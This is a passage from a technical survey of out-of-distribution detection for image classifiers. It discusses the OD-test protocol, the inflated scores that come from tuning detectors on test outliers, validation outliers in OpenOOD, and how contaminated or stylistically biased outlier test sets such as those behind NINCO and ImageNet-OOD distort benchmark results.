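$$\hat p(k \mid x) = r(x)\,\hat p(k \mid x, \text{ID}) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K},$$

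where $\hat p(k \mid x, \text{ID})$ comes from an ordinary classifier. This has the same form as the ideal output under outlier exposure. If $r(x)$ is provably at most 0.1 around some outlier and there are ten classes, confidence there is at most $0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19$, whatever the classifier does.

The guarantee covers only small changes to a particular outlier for which someone has computed the bound. For a new kind of outlier, the bound may be high. Certification is therefore useful against people who manipulate inputs, but much less useful against unfamiliar inputs.

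### When example outliers are worth using

Li and colleagues conclude that an "anything else" class can work if its examples share some structure and represent the outliers the system will encounter. They consider this unrealistic for autonomous driving, where each unexpected object may differ from the last.

Training on example outliers is much better suited to a food classifier that receives selfies. Its developers can search past uploads for the selfies, pets and screenshots that make up most of the unwanted images. Training on these is sensible even if it doesn't help detect other outliers, because these cause most of the errors. The developers should still hold back some kinds of image for testing, for example by training on selfies and pets and testing on screenshots. If they have only one small collection of outliers, it is probably more useful as a test set, because without one they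 cannot tell whether any detector works.

If the system also has to label blurred or badly lit food, a separate detection network may be better. Shafaei and colleagues point out that the detector need not use the same model as the classifier. Training only the detector on outliers leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, although the detector may still reject some blurred photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

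## Testing on outliers that were not used for tuning

Tuning a detector usually requires examples of outliers, and in early papers these came from the same dataset as the test outliers. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN this way, and Lee and colleagues did the same with their Mahalanobis detector. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, the preprint of their 2019 paper, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argue that such tests are too optimistic, because a deployed detector will receive outliers that differ from the ones its developers collected. They propose OD-test, a protocol that takes the tuning outliers and the test outliers from different datasets.

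### Recognising the dataset

Researchers who tune a detector on some images from an outlier dataset normally test it on the rest. This prevents the detector from scoring well by memorising individual images, but it can still score well by recognising features that the dataset's images share.

Suppose the ID images are photographs of cats and dogs, and the outliers used for tuning are images of house numbers, which mostly have flat backgrounds and a few sharp edges. Parameters that lower the score of any image with a flat background will work as well in a test on new house numbers as they did in tuning, so the test result will be excellent. But they may not lower the score of a photograph of a horse in a meadow, which is also an outlier.

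In ordinary supervised learning, the error on a test set is a good estimate of the error in use because we assume that both sets of inputs come from the same distribution. Shafaei and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for outliers. Nobody knows the distribution of the outliers that a deployed system will receive, and the error on one distribution can't be used to estimate the error on another without further assumptions.

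### The OD-test protocol

OD-test uses a source dataset $D_s$, which is the ID data, and a pool of outlier datasets. It has four steps:

1. Fit everything that the method needs on the training part of $D_s$ alone. For MSP this means training the classifier. The result is a family of possible detectors, one for each setting of the remaining parameters. For MSP, the only remaining parameter is the threshold.
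2. Pick one outlier dataset $D_v$ for validation, and choose the parameters that best separate it from the validation part of $D_s$.
3. Keep these parameters, pick a different outlier dataset $D_t$, and measure how accurately the detector separates it from the test part of $D_s$.
4. Repeat this for every combination of $D_v$ and $D_t$, and average the results.

With $n$ outlier datasets, the final figure for one source dataset is

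$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{v}\sum_{t \neq v} \text{accuracy}(r_v;\, D_s, D_t),$$

where $r_v$ is the detector tuned on outlier dataset $v$. The older protocol is the case $t = v$. A method that needs no outliers for tuning skips the second step, so its result does not depend on $v$.

Shafaei and colleagues average over all combinations because a single pair of outlier datasets could make a detector look better or worse than it is. If the validation and test outliers are very similar, a detector can do well by overfitting, just as in the older protocol. Results also depend on how similar the outliers are to the source data. A new breed of dog is much harder to separate from ImageNet than random noise is.

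### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A classifier is trained to recognize ten kinds of animal, and its developers use MSP as the detection score. They have ten ID photographs, ten images of random noise as validation outliers, and ten photographs of kinds of animal not used in training as test outliers.

| Images | MSP, in increasing order |
| --- | --- |
| ID photographs | 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.84, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 |
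| Noise | 0.17, 0.19, 0.20, 0.22, 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.31, 0.33 |
| Unseen animals | 0.38, 0.43, 0.52, 0.57, 0.60, 0.66, 0.74, 0.81, 0.90, 0.95 |

The developers set the threshold at 0.45. It accepts all ten ID photographs and rejects all ten noise images, for an accuracy of 100%. With the unseen animals in place of the noise, the same threshold still accepts the ten ID photographs but rejects only two of the ten outliers. The accuracy is now 12 out of 20, or 60%, where guessing would give 50%. (To keep the example short, the same ID photographs appear in both steps. OD-test uses separate ones.)

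Of the 40-point fall, 25 points are lost because the animals are harder than noise to tell from the ID photographs. Even the best threshold for the animals, such as 0.61, would give only 75%, so more careful tuning could not recover those points. The other 15 points are lost because the developers chose 0.45 instead of 0.61. Both thresholds separate the noise perfectly, so the validation outliers gave the developers no reason to prefer 0.61.

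The AUROC also falls, from 1 on the noise to 0.82 on the animals, but it does not depend on the threshold. Comparing AUROCs on two outlier datasets would therefore not reveal the badly placed threshold, and comparing accuracies mixes the threshold's effect with the difficulty of the images. Isolating the effect of tuning requires keeping the test outliers fixed and changing only the outliers used to tune the detector.

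### The experiments of 2018

Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10. The images range from 784 values in MNIST to 27,648 in STL-10. The outliers for each source were the other five datasets, the typeface characters of notMNIST, and uniform and Gaussian noise. The researchers resized the outliers to fit the source images and left out classes that appeared in both datasets, such as the nine that CIFAR-100 shares with Tiny ImageNet.

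The pool gives 46 compatible pairs of a source and an outlier dataset, and 308 triplets of source, validation and test datasets. These counts fit four sources with eight possible outlier datasets each and two sources with seven each. The two with seven are presumably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have nearly the same classes, so neither can serve as an outlier dataset for the other. Shafaei and colleagues ran 34 variants of the detectors on all 308 triplets, which made 10,472 experiments, and 22 variants on the 46 pairs, which added 1,012.

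The detectors that needed a classifier used either VGG-16 or ResNet-50, two standard image networks. Every test had equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and accuracy was the only metric. Shafaei and colleagues used a single metric because earlier papers had reported several on many pairs of datasets, which made it easy to claim the best result on one metric in a limited setting. Measuring accuracy also means that each method has to set its own threshold, and that guessing always gives 50%.

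#### The binary classifier

The clearest evidence for the bias comes from training a network to tell the source data from the validation outliers, a method few people would recommend. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but averaged 68%, with either network, when the outliers came from a third dataset. If it still accepted almost all ID images, it rejected only about 36% of the new outliers.

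A difference in difficulty, like the one between house cats and noise in the invented example, is a much weaker explanation here because the datasets were used in turn as validation and test outliers. The near-perfect figure and the 68% are averages over almost the same collection of datasets, so most of the gap must come from what the network learned about the validation outliers.

The older protocol can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. On the 46 pairs, the binary classifier looks like an excellent detector. Shafaei and colleagues therefore warn in their conference poster that a two-dataset evaluation can be too optimistic in identifying the best method.

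#### The other detectors

ODIN did best on the larger images, but all the methods averaged only roughly 60% to 78% accuracy there. On the small grey images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, much simpler methods worked as well or better. One of them uses no neural network and measures the pixel-by-pixel distance from the input to the nearest training images. With a single nearest neighbour, it had a higher average accuracy over all 308 triplets than a threshold on MSP or an ensemble of five networks, although it was close to guessing on large, varied images.

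The number of classes seemed to matter more than image size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images of the same size, but most methods were significantly less accurate when the source was CIFAR-100. The nearest-neighbour method was the exception. It also did better on STL-10 than on Tiny ImageNet, even though STL-10 images are larger. Shafaei and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of Tiny ImageNet.

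The density model PixelCNN++ did surprisingly badly. In some settings its accuracy was below 50%, which with balanced classes is worse than guessing and means that it rejected a larger share of the ID images than of the outliers. Shafaei and colleagues got better results on every source dataset by scoring images with the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They suspect that PixelCNN++ estimates the density well only near the training data. Another possible reason is that density models often assign a high density to simple images, such as those of house numbers.

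More accurate classifiers were not better outlier detectors on average. ResNet-50 generally labelled images more accurately than VGG-16, but MSP and ODIN both detected outliers better with VGG-16. Training with a loss that lets a network give every class a low probability consistently lowered detection accuracy compared with ordinary softmax training, even though the loss seems well suited to detection because it lets the network reject every class.

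#### How far the results carry

The argument for a third dataset does not depend on these networks, but the ranking of the detectors does. VGG-16 dates from 2014 and ResNet-50 from 2015, the largest images were 96 pixels wide, and the energy score, Mahalanobis distance and newer detectors were not tested. The experiments therefore don't show that ODIN is the best detector today, or that 80% is still the upper limit.

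The averages also depend on which datasets are in the pool. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, five of the eight other datasets contain digits, letters, greyscale pictures of clothing or random noise, and only three contain colour photographs. Adding two more kinds of noise would change every method's average accuracy, and might change the ranking, even though the detectors themselves would be the same. Shafaei and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for their averages, but the 308 results are far from independent because they share six source datasets and the same few trained networks, so the intervals are too narrow.

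As in the invented example, a low accuracy can come from a score that ranks the images badly or from a good score with a badly placed threshold, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which. The figure also applies only when half of all inputs are outliers, which is unlikely in most applications. Shafaei and colleagues leave it to the people who build the application to account for other proportions and for how serious each of the two kinds of error is.

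### Detectors with nothing to tune

One response to OD-test is to use a score without tunable parameters. MSP, the largest logit and the energy score at temperature 1 have none except the threshold, which one can set using ID images alone. Techapanurak and colleagues designed a stronger score with the same property and tested it under the protocol of Shafaei and colleagues, but they replaced accuracy with AUROC and added more outlier datasets.

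Their method replaces the last layer of the classifier. The new layer leaves the lengths of the feature vector $h$ and the class weights $w_k$ out of the logit and keeps only the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta_k = \frac{w_k \cdot h}{\lVert w_k \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s\cos\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

The factor $s$ is necessary because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without scaling, the largest possible probability with ten classes would be about 0.45. A small extra branch of the network, trained along with the rest, computes $s$ from each image's features. The detection score is the largest cosine, which takes one forward pass to compute.

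Techapanurak and colleagues also tested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector both ways, tuned on the test dataset and tuned on others. The AUROCs for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 isolate the effect of tuning, because the test outliers are the same in both cases:

| Test outliers | MSP | ODIN, tuned on the same dataset | ODIN, tuned on others | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on others | Largest cosine |
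| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77% | 88% | 86% | 97% | 75% | 98% |
| House numbers | 77% | 92% | 80% | 96% | 69% | 97% |
| Food-101 | 84% | 91% | 84% | 67% | 63% | 91% |

The columns for "others" are averages over many tuning datasets. Techapanurak and colleagues label the rows of that table as tuning datasets, but they must be test datasets, because the values for MSP and the cosine score, which have nothing to tune, are identical to those in their table of single test datasets.

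Under the older protocol, the Mahalanobis detector is nearly perfect on house numbers and far ahead of MSP, but it is worse than MSP when tuned on other datasets. Its score then averages 69%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, because some tuning datasets worked well and others produced a detector much worse than guessing. No single tuning dataset was best for every kind of outlier. Scenes or Gaussian noise worked best for detecting Tiny ImageNet, and handwritten or typeface characters worked best for detecting pictures of clothing.

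The size of the effect varied a lot between networks. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on house numbers fell only from 99.3% to 98.6%. But with the same network, ODIN's AUROC on Food-101 fell from 89.2% to 80.3%, while MSP's was 89.7%. ODIN is identical to MSP when its temperature is 1 and its pixel change is 0, so in this case tuning on the wrong outliers was worse than not tuning.

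Using the cosine score lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.7% for the DenseNet and from 81.0% to 78.5% for the Wide ResNet. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary network for classification and using the new one only for detection, which doubles the number of networks to train and run. Anyone who has to work with an already trained classifier cannot use the method.

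A method with no hyperparameters can still depend on outliers if its designers used them to choose between versions. Techapanurak and colleagues compared versions of the last layer by how well they detected resized Tiny ImageNet images. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 96.5% with a fixed scale of 32 and 62.0% with a fixed scale of 128. Computing the scale from the features gave 95.2%, and removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from the last layer raised this to 97.7%. Users never see these design choices, which were compared on one of the test datasets. This probably did little harm, since the score also did well on house numbers and other images that look nothing like Tiny ImageNet. "Hyperparameter-free" means that the user has nothing to tune. The only way to check whether a design works on other outliers is to test it on ones that were not available to its designers.

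### Validation outliers in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues describe tuning on test outliers as a widespread error. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, therefore supplies separate validation outliers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs. No validation class appears among the test outliers. For each detector, the software tries candidate parameter values and keeps those with the highest AUROC on the validation images.

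Testing on outliers that were not used for tuning removes the most direct form of leakage, in which information about the test outliers reaches the detector through tuning. It is still less strict than OD-test because some tuning and test outliers come from the same source. The rest of Tiny ImageNet is one of the two near-OOD test datasets for CIFAR, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD test datasets for ImageNet. Although the classes differ, a detector could gain by learning something about how Tiny ImageNet images look. The other test datasets come from other sources, so readers can check for this problem by comparing results across datasets. A gain that appears only on Tiny ImageNet deserves less trust than one that also appears on textures and house numbers.

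OpenOOD v1.5 also designates a single validation set per benchmark, whereas OD-test averages over all its validation sets. Everyone then tunes on the same images, which makes results comparable, but the results describe only detectors tuned on that set.

Several papers from 2026 show how researchers now handle the problem:

- *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tunes all the detectors it compares on the OpenOOD v1.5 validation images. The search was uneven, however. ReAct had three candidate settings, ASH had seven, and the paper's own method had 80.
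- *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also keeps the classes of the validation and test outliers apart, and notes that earlier studies occasionally tuned on test samples.
- *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) uses the OpenOOD validation outliers only to choose between MSP and the entropy of the class probabilities. It selects the settings of the networks themselves by classification accuracy.
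- *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses no real outliers for tuning. It chooses among 32 combinations of settings by how well each detects images of Gaussian noise.
- *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks and rules out the use of any OOD samples for calibration.

Tuning on the test outliers was common in 2018. None of these papers does it, but they are only a handful and not a survey. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls its final evaluations "strictly unbiased" because the classes don't overlap. That claim is too strong, because a detector can still learn what the images of one collection have in common.

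### How much of the bias remains

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measure the remaining bias directly. For each outlier dataset in a benchmark, they fit a detector twice. The first time they use half the images of that dataset, and the second time they use images from all the other outlier datasets. Both versions then face the same test, the unused half of the dataset and the same ID images. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC, averaged over the datasets, the inflation:

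$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t) - h(t)\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of outlier datasets, $w(t)$ is the AUROC on dataset $t$ after fitting on $t$ itself, and $h(t)$ is the AUROC after fitting on the others. Because the test images are identical, a difference in difficulty cannot produce inflation.

They did this for 11 ImageNet networks and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. All the detectors start from the features of an image and its distances to the class means, as in the Mahalanobis detector, but they differ in how much they fit to the outliers. The simplest fits nothing. It compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. The next combines the same two numbers using one tunable constant. The others fit a linear rule or a small neural network to 13 summary numbers, or to the whole feature vector. The AUROCs were:

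| What the detector fits to outliers | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Linear rule on 13 summary numbers | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Small network on 13 summary numbers | 93.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
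| Linear rule on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, the linear rule on all features beats the untuned score by 9.8 points when the same outlier dataset is used for tuning and testing, but by only 2.5 points when the test dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, the same change turns a 13.7-point gain into a 6.1-point loss. Someone who followed the older protocol would choose this rule on both benchmarks, even though it is the worst of the five on CIFAR-100 when the test dataset is new.

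Lee and Kang tested the more common practice, choosing the single constant on the validation outliers that OpenOOD designates, and found no inflation on either benchmark. A detector with one parameter can encode very little about a particular dataset, so it has little capacity to overfit.

The number of parameters explains only a small part of the inflation. Enlarging the network on the 13 summary numbers until it had about 540,000 parameters raised the inflation by only 1.6 points. It mattered more whether the inputs to the fit show which class an image is close to. Suppose that a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and that house numbers tend to get features near those of trucks. A rule that receives the three distances in a fixed order can learn to reject images that are close to trucks. This works on new house numbers, but not on outliers that are close to dogs. If the distances are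 sorted from smallest to largest, the rule receives the same three numbers without their classes, so it cannot learn this shortcut. In Lee and Kang's experiments, the sorted version had less inflation than the unsorted one on every network.

The largest figures in the table are not estimates of the error in published results, because few papers fit a rule to the whole feature vector using test outliers, and Lee and Kang studied only detectors based on distances to class means. Their work appeared in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. But it directly tests the claim that Shafaei and colleagues made eight years earlier, and confirms it for flexible detectors, though mostly not for tuning a single constant.

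Lee and Kang also varied the number of outlier datasets used in the fit. Inflation fell with each dataset they added and was still falling when they had no more to add. Shafaei and colleagues argue that new kinds of outliers can always appear, however large the validation set is. A more varied set of validation outliers reduces this inflation, but no available set eliminates it.

### The choice of validation outliers

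Even a result that isn't inflated can depend on which outliers the researchers used for tuning. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. The FPR@95 on a given test dataset varied so much with the tuning dataset that the ranking of the detectors could change.

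This is compatible with Lee and Kang's finding about a single constant. Lee and Kang ask whether the reported score is higher than the detector would achieve on new outliers, while Mondal and colleagues ask how much the score would change with another validation set. If two detectors differ by one point and a different tuning dataset changes each score by three, the benchmark gives no good reason to prefer either detector, even if both results were reported honestly. Mondal and colleagues also include detectors with more parameters, whose results can vary more.

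Tuning on random noise avoids the choice of an outlier dataset but requires choosing a noise level. Mondal and colleagues found that the results depend strongly on this level, which earlier papers don't discuss and presumably set by hand. Noise can also be too easy to detect. In the invented example, every threshold between 0.33 and 0.62 separated the noise perfectly, so there was no way to tell from the noise which of them would work for unseen animals. Other parameters have the same problem if several settings detect nearly 100% of the noise.

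Mondal and colleagues propose taking the validation outliers from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, one could set aside the trucks, train a second network on the other nine classes, and look for the detector parameters that best separate trucks from those nine. Repeating this with other classes and averaging the results makes the choice of parameters depend less on trucks. The detector for the original ten-class network then uses these parameters. The number of classes to set aside must also be chosen. The simulated outliers lack variety if it is too small, and the second network no longer resembles the original if it is too large. Mondal and colleagues choose the number by how well the tuned detector does on fresh samples of the same simulated data.

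In their experiments, this method consistently did better than noise or adversarially altered images for detectors with many parameters. For detectors with few parameters, all the approaches did about equally well, which again suggests that it is hard to choose a very bad value for a single constant. The main drawback is that the method requires training several extra networks, a serious obstacle for classifiers that need as much computation as those trained on ImageNet. The simulated outliers are also all near-OOD, since they come from the same collection as the ID images. Mondal and colleagues expect a detector that handles these hard cases to handle easier ones too, but this is a hypothesis, and the parameters that best reject an unseen kind of vehicle may not be the best for rejecting a page of text.

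### Setting up the tuning for a new test

The developers of a food classifier might have five collections of unwanted images: selfies, pets, screenshots, receipts and landscapes. They can tune on four of them, test on the fifth, and repeat this until each has been the test set once. The full OD-test also takes five rounds of tuning, but it tunes on one collection at a time and tests on each of the other four, which produces 20 results. These results show how much the outcome depends on the tuning data, but tuning on four collections is closer to what the developers would do before deployment.

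Outlier collections from the same source should all be used for tuning or all for testing. If the selfies and the pets come from one photo-sharing site, a detector tuned on the selfies can learn how that site compresses images, inflating its result on the pets. The two should then count as a single collection, even though they have no class in common.

The results for each collection are worth reporting separately, next to those of a score with nothing to tune, such as the energy score. If tuning makes a detector better than the energy score on selfies and pets but worse on receipts, an average would hide this. The chosen parameters are informative too. If the best percentile for ReAct is 90 in every round, the developers can use it with some confidence, but if it is 65 in one round and 99 in another, the detector's performance after deployment will depend on which outliers arrive.

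## Choosing and cleaning the outlier test sets

Keeping test outliers out of tuning does little good if the outliers are faulty. Some sets contain objects from the classifier's own classes, so a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. In others, the images differ from the training images in style or processing as well as in class, so a detector can reject them without detecting the new class. A set can also be so easy that every reasonable detector does well on it, or it can include a class from the network's own training data.

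### Known objects among the outliers

Suppose the outliers for the cat-and-dog classifier are photographs of living rooms, and some show a cat asleep on the sofa. The classifier labels these images correctly and the detector accepts them, but the test counts each acceptance as a false positive.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for such cases in the outlier datasets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. They inspected 400 random images from each dataset and counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of the thousand ImageNet classes, even in the background. By this standard, more than half of the images in three of the datasets were ID. Sometimes the class names overlap, as with "hayfield" in the scene collection Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other cases are incidental, such as an airplane in a photograph labelled "sky" or a plate next to a table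 knife, and comparing class names would not reveal them.

The effect on the scores is easy to work out. If a share $c$ of the test set shows known objects, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $f$ of the real outliers, then the measured false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f.$$

For Places, $c$ is 0.595. If the ID images in Places scored like ordinary ImageNet images, $a$ would be 0.95, and a detector that rejected every real outlier would still have an FPR@95 of 57% and an AUROC of only about 0.70.

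Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how much cleaning changes the results of a strong recent classifier, EVA02-L. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each full dataset and on the images that had passed the inspection by Bitterwolf and colleagues, and reported the lowest FPR@95 in each case:

| Outlier dataset | Share of images with ImageNet objects | FPR@95, full dataset | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
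| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
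| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Mean | 32.9% | 22.6% | 12.2% |

On average, then, nearly half of the measured false positive rate disappeared. For Places, the formula above also gives a value of $a$ much lower than 0.95. The detectors accepted only a little over a third of the images with ImageNet objects, probably because many of those objects are small or partly hidden.

The size of the fall is somewhat uncertain. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, and choosing the best of 21 detectors on so few images favours lucky results. This effect seems small, since the cleaned rates average 11.2% when weighted by sample size, while the best single detector on all 2,715 cleaned images together accepted 12.2%. Bitterwolf and colleagues also left out images they found unclear, which may well be harder than the rest, so some of the fall may come from removing difficult outliers.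 All the figures are for one network.

Contamination can also change which detector looks best, because a better detector recognises more of the known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with some oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the image to be accepted, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough for the image to be rejected, which counted as correct. When the researchers removed the ID images from Species, the transformer's FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the uncleaned dataset had hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage.

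Some earlier explanations of detector failures may need revising because some outlier test images show in-distribution objects. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores failed on the "Striped" textures, perhaps because networks mistake striped cloth for zebras. But Bitterwolf and colleagues report that images in this class often show actual zebras, so a confident "zebra" prediction is correct for those images.

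### Cleaning by hand: NINCO

Automatic filtering by class name leaves many ID images in the test sets. Five of the datasets in the table take their classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes. Their makers tried to exclude those thousand, but between 20% and 53% of the images were still ID. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and the hierarchy omits many relations that matter here. For instance, it places "police dog" neither above nor below any other dog class, but most "police dog" images show German shepherds.

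Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built a new test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), by inspecting every image themselves:

1. They chose candidate classes, mostly from the Species dataset, and checked each one against WordNet's definitions, the taxonomy of the naturalists' site iNaturalist, and Wikipedia.
2. They rejected a class if it fitted any of the names in an ImageNet label. The label for orangutans includes the scientific name of the Bornean species alone, but also the general word "orangutan", so the Sumatran orangutan is not a valid outlier. The northern elephant seal is valid because it is not a sea lion.
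3. They looked at each image next to the five ImageNet classes that a vision transformer considered most likely, as a reminder of what to look for.
4. They removed every image in which an ID object was even partly visible, every ambiguous image, and every image that didn't show the outlier itself, such as a photograph of an animal's tracks.

This left 5,879 images in 64 classes. The reminders in the third step could have introduced a slight bias, since people are more likely to notice an object if its name is on the screen. Images of known objects that the transformer missed may have stayed in the set more often than images of ones it recognised.

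Dividing the outliers into classes is as useful as cleaning them. The best detector in the original tests, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 27.5% of the outliers on average over the 64 classes. But it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network usually classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. A developer whose system will receive many images of doughnuts needs the rate for that class. However, the rates for single classes are rough because a class has only about 92 images on average. At that size, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

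#### Synthetic unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues supplement NINCO with 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including entirely black, white and grey ones. They call these sets unit tests, after the checks programmers run on individual parts of a program. Each set has 400 images with the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The result to report is the number of failed tests, because averaging them into the main score would hide the failures. Such failures can matter in practice, since a camera with a covered lens may well produce a black image.

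Some detectors that did well on photographs still failed these tests. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. MSP failed a different test on the same network, accepting 60.5% of that test's images.

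### Shortcuts from style and processing

A clean outlier set may still differ from the ID images in ways unrelated to class. The black frame around some of ODIN's test images is an extreme case. Shrinking a large photograph to CIFAR-10 size leaves subtler traces, such as unusually smooth or jagged edges, which depend on the software used. If only the outliers were resized with that software, a detector can use these traces to reject them.

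*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly. Existing detectors did well on far-OOD datasets, where the shift in style is large, but much worse when the test included near-OOD images along with ID images in an unfamiliar style.

One remedy is to change what counts as an outlier. In 2021 a group led by Jingkang Yang proposed semantically coherent benchmarks, which sort images by what they show rather than by which dataset they come from. A dog image from Tiny ImageNet is ID for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has a class for dogs. A detector that merely recognises Tiny ImageNet images would reject it and score lower. The other remedy, which Ahmed and Courville chose, is to take the outliers from the same source as the training images.

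#### ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took the second route. They started from ImageNet-21K, whose images came from the same collection process as the thousand ImageNet classes, and removed classes in several rounds:

- They removed the thousand classes themselves and everything above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream, which is an ImageNet class.
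- They removed all living things, because WordNet's biological categories are inconsistent. "Herbivore" is not listed above "cattle", although its images show cattle.
- They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably place in a known category. A network that has learned only dogs and vehicles might in effect distinguish animals from vehicles, so it's unclear whether a cat should count as new.
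- They spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones, which excluded violas because they look like violins. A further six hours went into removing mislabelled images.

The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Yang and colleagues then compared nine detectors on it and on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different collection. These are some of their average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks:

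| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O and lost to it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. The largest gain of any detector over MSP on ImageNet-OOD was 0.9 points. The gains on OpenImage-O, the older dataset, may therefore have come from differences in how people collected the images.

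This comparison alone doesn't prove that, because the two datasets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD has no plants or animals. Yang and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They used ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known ImageNet classes, and measured how often a rendition of a known class scores higher than a photograph of an unseen one. This rate, the AUROC, was 48% for MSP, 39% for the energy score and 36% for ViM. All three detectors more often treated the unfamiliar style, rather than the unseen class, as the stronger sign of an outlier, and the two newer ones did this much more often than MSP.

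They also zoomed in on a single photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still labeled correctly with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, ViM scored the photograph higher than over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, it scored the photograph higher than only 61.6% of them. This is only one example, but the test is easy to repeat on a thousand images.

#### An untrained network as a check

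Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have not learned any classes, so a detector that still separates two sets of images must be using some general property of the pixels. The AUROC was above 0.5 for blurred ImageNet images, below 0.5 for noisy ones and for the renditions, and close to 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD.

Scoring a new test set with a randomly initialized network is a quick check because it requires no training. An AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction points to a shortcut. An AUROC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, because a trained network may pick up differences in style that an untrained one does not.

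A more elaborate approach is to measure both kinds of shift for each image. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) separates an image's features into a semantic part and a covariate part. For each part, it computes the distance from the test image to the nearest ID image:

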